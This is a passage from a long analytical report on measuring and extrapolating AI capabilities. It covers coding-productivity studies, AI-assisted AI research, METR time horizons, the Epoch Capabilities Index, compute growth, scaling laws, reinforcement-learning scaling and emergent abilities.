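Demirer and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. The tools have improved since, but the two newer studies reach different conclusions about how much of the gains they found comes from better models. Demirer and colleagues mostly credit the models, because the gain among people who took up Claude Code as soon as it came out held steady for months and then jumped when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, arrived. The other study,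 by He and colleagues, found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use. But when the researchers tested for a jump in a month with no new model, they found one as large as those after real releases. They concluded that their data could not separate the effect of better models from that of more practised users.

### Why the gain shrinks on its way to the product

Suppose a new feature takes a developer ten hours, four to write and six to review, test and release. If AI wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take six hours, so she could finish at most two-thirds more features in the same time. To finish more than that, she would need to shorten the reviewing, testing and releasing.

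Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of human attention. Each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with fresh effort. If AI multiplies the incoming work by $A$ and the human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by the factor

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

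Here $\theta$ is how strongly the stage depends on incoming work (a 1% increase in that work raises output by about $\theta$%), and $\sigma$ is how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues find that a $\sigma$ of 0.25 fits their data, which makes $\rho$ equal to $-3$. If $\theta$ is 0.5, for illustration, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited supply. After another stage of the same kind, the 26% gain shrinks to 10%. With $\theta = 0.9$, the gain at the first of these stages is capped at 115%.

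The value of 0.25 comes from the shrinking pattern that the model is meant to explain, so the good fit is not independent evidence for the explanation. The formula also keeps human effort fixed at every stage, although a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time on review. A count of releases doesn't measure how much each release contains, and a team that ships once a month may be putting more into each version.

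He and colleagues saw code review become a bottleneck at their company. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but some defects take a long time to surface and some never lead to a reversal.

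Software may face another bottleneck after release. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four app marketplaces and found that the total had risen since mid-2025, but they found no increase in how much people used new programs in the first three months after release. This could be because the extra programs weren't much good or because people had no time to discover them, and the data fit both explanations.

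Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* cites figures from Freelancer.com showing that listings for freelancers to correct AI-made work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026. One editor repaired an AI-generated tarot deck of roughly a hundred images, spending two to three hours per card on errors such as extra fingers and two left feet. Generating a first draft in a minute saves little time if the draft then needs hours of repair.

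### Research

Research is hard to judge because there is no known right answer to compare it with. Blind peer review is one option, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses a better method, called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't have seen the answer, and the people who wrote that paper then grade the agent's work.

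The test covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either paper's research question. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Still, a system that can build and run experiments for six days and learn little from them lacks something that most benchmarks don't test, perhaps the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments.

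Mathematics makes grading easier, since a proof is either valid or not. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 open problems, and AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. Solving two open problems would be an achievement for a human mathematician, but the 3% success rate also shows that a model can be far from reliable on questions nobody has answered.

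### AI that builds AI

If AI speeds up AI research, the systems that result could speed it up further. Evidence on whether this has begun comes mostly from the companies involved. In its R&D Automation Index, which uses ratings from its own models, Anthropic reports that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The company still found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is about what one would expect if the remaining 74% of the work limits the overall pace. OpenAI has published its own results on internal research tasks, which the writer Ramez Naam interprets as flat.

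Outsiders can look at public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests in more than 2,000 public repositories from AI developers and related organisations. By the end of the period studied, 17% of the pull requests show traces of AI use. The true share must be higher, because people can use AI without leaving a trace, and companies do their most important work in private.

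In the same analysis, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of eight percentage points. The gap disappears after adjusting for who submitted the changes, so the people who use AI most may be people whose work gets less review anyway.

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how strongly each link responds to the one before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses each response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another, and multiplies the elasticities around the loop. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and that extra research makes AI another 5% better, the elasticities are 0.5 and 1, and their product is 0.5. The next rounds add 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, for a total improvement of about 20%, twice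 the original. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI might improve on the benchmarks of AI research without improving at much else, in which case the loop could speed up while most other work changed little.

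### Ability or institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different explanation for modest results in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They attribute slow adoption to institutions rather than to a lack of ability in the systems. Companies have to reorganise, customers have to trust the product, and somebody has to take responsibility when it fails.

By some measures, adoption has been fast. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 16 to 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects were using coding agents when the tools were only months old. Narayanan and Kapoor's point applies better to reorganizing work around a tool, which is slower and harder than trying it. The company that He and colleagues studied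 took ten months to double its count of pull requests, even with willing managers and unlimited access.

Institutions can't explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index, though, because nobody has to adopt the work. The agent gets a brief, evaluators look at what it made, and even the best system fails nearly four times out of five. Institutions can't explain the results in the two research papers either. They are a more plausible explanation in software, where the code often works but a person has to check it before it is used. Even that is partly a matter of ability, since a company could drop the human check if it had good reason to trust the code.

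These findings, including the 30% increase in releases, are a poor guide to what a mature artificial mind could produce. In Demirer and colleagues' model, output is capped only while some stage still needs a person. A mature artificial mind could presumably both write and review code, and would then face different limits, such as how long a physical experiment takes or how many new programs people want to try.

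Like the other scales based on human performance, the automation rate would reach its maximum well before AI systems became mature minds. Mazeika and colleagues also rank AI systems against each other on a scale that continues past the human level. But the evaluators are people who have about half an hour per comparison, and they can rank two products only if they can tell which is better.

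## Extending the trends in measured capability

Scores and finished jobs show what AI systems could do on one date. Over time, these results form trends, and much of what people expect of AI in the 2030s comes from extending them. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index track what models can do, while effective compute tracks the resources used to make and run them. All three have grown fairly steadily for years, so a forecast for next year is easy to make. It is harder to justify extending the trends to a system that is nothing like the ones measured.

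### Task length

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success at each task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

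The curve is a logistic regression, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as follows. If $p(t)$ is a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, then

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

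In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, as 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the formula simplifies to odds of success equal to 16 hours divided by the length of the task. A 4-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and a 160-hour task has odds of 1 to 10, or 9%. For a 99% chance of success, the task could take a person no longer than about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

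The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also stresses that its human times come from people who are new to the project. An experienced employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

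In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Older set (170 tasks) | Newer set (228 tasks) | Confidence interval, newer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
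| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR found that the frontier horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The apparent speed depends partly on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the older task set gives a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131, even though the two sets share most of their tasks and METR tested mostly the same models on both.

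In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

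### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a plateau near that limit does not show that models have stopped improving.

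The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues described in 2025, avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Nguyen and Fithian class it as an application of item-response theory, the statistics used to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores.

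When a benchmark saturates, researchers can keep measuring progress with a harder one, provided that some models have taken both. Suppose an older model gets 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, and a newer model gets 60% on the hard test but hasn't taken the easy one. The older model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so researchers can estimate how the newer model would have done on the easy one.

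The drawback of an index is that its scale has no natural unit. A score of 166 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, whereas a horizon of two hours can be understood by itself. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order changes with the subject. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

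Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models on METR's chart.

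Progress at Anthropic may have been faster still. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

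This goes beyond the evidence Anthropic published in September, when it reported no sustained twofold acceleration. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders also have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

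### The growth of effective compute

Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of effective compute from three growth rates. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware each year. Better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. The product is

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25,$$

which they round down to ten. For algorithms, they cite another estimate of about sixfold a year, which would double the total.

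Spending is the factor most likely to slow down. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade, it would be about 9,500 times as high as now. Technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing, so that would be many times the output of the world economy. If spending stayed constant, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year.

Genewein and colleagues use a slightly lower figure, fourfold a year, to estimate the future cost of running today's AI. A job that costs a billion dollars in computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The extrapolation is comparatively cautious because it assumes only that things AI can already do will get cheaper.

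Tenfold growth in effective compute need not produce tenfold growth in ability. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that each fixed gain in ability will require multiplying compute again, in which case exponential growth in compute would produce only linear progress. They also consider it possible that ability will grow in proportion to compute. Scaling laws give some insight into how performance responds to compute, but only over a limited range.

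### From sixteen hours to a research field

The time horizon is the easiest of these measures to extrapolate, because its unit seems to mean the same thing at every length. A task of $T$ hours is $\log_2(T/16)$ doublings away from METR's limit of 16 hours. The table uses METR's three doubling times and a working year of 2,000 hours. Its last row is the low end of Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI, 10,000 experts working for ten years.

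| Human work | Hours | Doublings | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 20 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 200 million | 23.6 | 6 years | 8 years | 13 years |

The first row is an ordinary forecast. The horizon doubled about eight times between GPT-4's three and a half minutes and 16 hours, so another three or four doublings is plausible. The wait also depends on the required reliability. If the 80% horizon starts at 4 hours, it is two doublings behind the 16-hour figure, which adds 6 to 13 months to every date.

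The last row is close to meaningless, though it looks as precise as the others, because it adds up everyone's hours in a research field as if they were one long task. A long task, in METR's sense, is one that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Researchers in a field do some work that is hard to split up, but also a great deal that they can do side by side.

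One could instead count only the ten years that pass, or 20,000 working hours for each expert. The same standard would then be about ten doublings away and take between two and a half and five and a half years to reach. Both counts fit the definition of a time horizon equally well.

As tasks get longer, the time a human needs to complete them becomes harder to measure, and eventually impossible. In May 2026, METR's measurements were reliable only up to 16 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian put the longest tasks then available at about 30 hours. Timing a one-year task would be possible but extremely expensive, since several experts would each have to spend a year on it and some would fail. A task longer than about 80,000 hours would outlast a forty-year career, so no one could finish it alone and there would be no human time to plot. Of the 23.6 doublings in the last row, 11.3 lie past that point.

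### How well the data fix the line

The upper end of METR's chart is based on little data. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, METR thought 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the slope of the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that changed every human time by the same factor would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

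A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes 131 days. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope of the trend line. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with little improvement, while going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks would take much more, even though both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better than their baseline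 formula.

They see no reason in advance to expect the straight-line relationship to hold for longer tasks. If month-long and year-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump from a month to a year after a modest improvement. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall even as models kept getting better.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line trend may therefore show ability on an arbitrary scale labeled in hours, much like the scale of Epoch's index.

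The forecast depends on which tasks and conditions are used to measure the time horizon. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 and its peers had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate, models would take nearly twelve years to reach a horizon of one work-month, compared with ten months on METR's trend. METR's figure is the better guide to what models can accomplish in practice, because they normally do write out their reasoning.

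Naam objects that the benchmark tasks are too tidy. He estimates from the companies' own data that AI completes real internal tasks with 80% reliability only for tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty or impossible requests. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag the benchmarks by five doublings, or about 22 months at the 131-day rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. This claim is less certain than the rest of his case. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may hand over different tasks as the models improve, and a switch to harder ones would hide some of the progress. It also reports that on longer research tasks, which take a person two to four hours,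 its agents' completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46%. The gap between benchmarks and real work is large, but a few months of data are not enough to tell how it will change.

### Exponential, step or S-curve

METR fitted several curves to data from models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve whose growth rate keeps rising). METR did not use an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

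To see why, take an S-shaped logistic curve with ceiling $L$. When it has reached the value $y$, the exponential that it followed at first has reached

$$\frac{y}{1-y/L}.$$

Suppose that time horizons follow an S-curve that levels off at 167 hours, or one work-month. When the S-curve reaches 16 hours, an exponential with the same early growth would be at 17.7, which is 11% higher. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to more than twice it, which is too wide to reveal that difference. With a doubling time of 131 days, the exponential would reach 167 hours fourteen months later, when the S-curve would be at 84. Even then, an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 would include both values. Telling the curves apart would take results from several models, and by then most of the growth would be over.

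The lack of a visible slowdown is good evidence about the next year but very poor evidence about whether there is a ceiling. METR's measurements are compatible with time horizons that never reach a work-year and with time horizons that pass it in 2028.

The same difficulty affects claims of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone might show a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out because they lie on a steeper line. Suppose a work-year is 30 months away at the old rate. A jump worth one extra doubling would cut that to about 26 months, and a lasting twofold acceleration would cut it to 15. People who can see only the public models may therefore disagree by almost a year without either side misreading the data.

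Extrapolated forecasts can also be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes a forecast she made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, and soon thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

### What the height of the line means

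Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, decline to use trend lines to predict when it will be built. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book on the subject, they accept that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they object that nobody knows which height on the line matters. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts text. People can project its future value quite well, but nobody could have worked out in advance which value would go with a given strength at chess. They had to build the model and watch it play.

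The time horizon partly answers the objection, since "completes software tasks that take a person a month" describes something an employer would notice. But its meaning is less certain than it seems, as the gap between METR's hours and the minutes in Naam's data shows. The objection applies more strongly to the Epoch index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Nobody could have predicted that from their index scores. The objection seems decisive for a mature mind, because nobody can say at what index score, time horizon or amount of compute such a mind would appear.

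The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more basic objection, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating an early success as the start of a continuous path to full intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A plot of the monkey's height might have followed a straight line until the monkey reached the top of the tree.

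Supporters of extrapolation can reply that this complaint hardly matters for near targets. If a model completes a month-long software project, it has done so whether or not it is on the path to more advanced intelligence. The complaint applies to extrapolating from such projects to general intelligence, and from there to a mature mind.

Another reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, is that AI researchers have a good record of overcoming obstacles, though they concede that unknown ones may remain. Computers could barely tell a cat from a car until a neural network called AlexNet made a breakthrough in 2012. They could not beat a world champion at Go until AlphaGo did in 2016, or write fluent text until GPT-3 in 2020. In mid-2025 Yudkowsky and Soares named long-term memory and consistent planning as current weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra's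 results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that planning, at least in games, has improved a great deal since.

The record is impressive, but Yudkowsky and Soares picked the examples in hindsight, and a list of solved problems leaves out the ones researchers are still stuck on. The record also partly supports Dreyfus's point, because AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 each depended on a different design. Progress was continuous only in the sense that somebody kept finding the next design. That is a reason to expect more designs, but not to expect them on schedule, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody knows how long any remaining obstacles would take to overcome.

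## Training experiments on how abilities change with scale

Newer AI models tend to have more compute, more data, better algorithms and better harnesses, so a chart of models by release date can't show how much each factor contributed. In a training experiment, researchers train the models themselves, changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. They mostly use small models, because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much, so they still have to extrapolate to large models.

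### How error falls with size and data

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its error, or loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^2$, or 7.4, equally likely tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With plenty of data and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

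$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%. For compute, the scaling exponent is 0.050, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The shape of the network hardly mattered, as a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few per cent.

This formula can't hold forever, since it implies that a big enough model would predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor, where $D$ is the number of training tokens:

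$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, which scaling can't change. The second term is the error from too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to predict that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, would outperform it for about the same compute if trained on more than four times as much text. The table works this out with the exponents 0.3392 and 0.2849. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, recovered these less rounded values from the original paper's source files.

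| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |

They then trained Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was about four times as large as the biggest model in their experiments, so the result tested a forecast beyond the range they had observed.

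The same episode shows how a controlled experiment can mislead. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. They disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for reducing the size of training updates in every run, which suited long runs and made short ones perform worse than they could have. Holding a factor fixed prevents it from causing differences between runs, but the result may be true only for the value chosen.

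### Where simple laws bend

Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that their own data curved slightly. Straight lines through the smallest, middle and largest models gave different forecasts, and they left the curvature for later work. In 2023 Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such "broken" scaling laws, in which the slope changes at one or more points. With a single break at size $d$, it has the form

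$$L(x) = E + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f},$$

where $E$ is the floor and $f$ sets how gradual the bend is. Well below $d$ the excess error falls with exponent $c_0$, and well above it with exponent $c_0+c_1$. If $f$ is 1 and $c_1$ is 0.1, the last factor differs from 1 by only a tenth of a per cent when $x$ is a hundredth of $d$. Such a formula can describe a bend that the data already cover, but it can't warn of one a hundredfold further on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models for this sort of reason, since different ranges can have different slopes.

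Even where the law holds, its constants may be less certain than reported. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered their data from a published figure and confirmed the exponent of about 0.50, but found a confidence interval 0.045 wide instead of the reported 0.001. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the wider interval makes the best model size uncertain by a factor of 1.9, compared with about 1% for the reported interval.

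### Reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, today's models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted its results with a curve that levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

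Here $R$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $R_0$ is its starting value, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is. When $B$ is 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, a model reaches 90% of its eventual gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times.

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. They fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), then continued training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the curve's prediction. This is a good result, though it covers only a doubling of compute.

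$A$ is the ceiling for a particular training setup, not the limit of reinforcement learning. With the early recipe, doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model reason for longer also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the training compute. The curve also has to level off somewhere, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

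Whether performance visibly levels off depends on the training run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same 200 training steps to fit Khatri and colleagues' curve, which levels off, and another that never does. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to almost twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve that never levels off, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics in both cases, but much less so for coding and planning.

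Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways to reason or just makes it use old ones more often. Training reduced the average number of strategies their model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the original model used once in 50 attempts would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time.

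Giving a model 1,024 attempts at each problem shows more of what it can do than giving it one. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the share of problems the model solved at least once rose from 34% to 51% with training. On several other benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, that share fell even though the model did better on a single attempt. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses each of its existing strategies could produce both results.

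### From falling error to new abilities

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and a hundred times its data would have a loss of about 1.75, three-quarters of the way from Chinchilla's loss to the lowest loss the formula allows. The formula doesn't predict what such a model could do that Chinchilla couldn't.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities are absent in small models and appear in large ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' scores. They called these abilities emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

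Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create such jumps. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), recounts that the jumps in arithmetic disappeared when Schaeffer's team measured how many tokens were wrong instead of counting only fully correct answers. Schaeffer's team also created apparent jumps in image tasks by choosing a suitable metric.

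If a task has $n$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 20-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 12% | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.0035% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.95 increases success on a 20-step task from about 1% to 36%, but success on a 200-step task stays near zero.

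The addition scores fit this explanation quite well. Suppose that each answer has three digits and that the model gets each digit right independently. The three models' scores then imply 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling of size between the first two models and 13 points between the last two, so there is no late leap. Real digits aren't independent, because of carrying, but the calculation shows that gradual gains in per-digit accuracy could explain most of the jump from 8% to 80%.

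The jump still matters. Someone who uses an AI system for a 20-step job may have no use for 19 correct steps, so a system whose success rate on the whole job rises from 1% to 36% has gone from useless to worth trying.

The reply suggests a better way to forecast. Researchers can measure success per step while success on the whole task is still close to zero, extend that smoother trend, and calculate when the whole task will become feasible. They need to know how many steps the task has, and the steps must be roughly independent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than $p^n$, and one whose early mistake spoils everything after it may do worse. Small errors in forecasting success per step also have larger effects on longer tasks. If success per step turns out to be 0.96 rather than 0.95, a 200-step task succeeds eight times as often. For work such as founding a new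 branch of mathematics, nobody could list the steps in advance. Krakauer and colleagues add that other studies have questioned how often a smoother metric removes the jump.

### Predicting task scores

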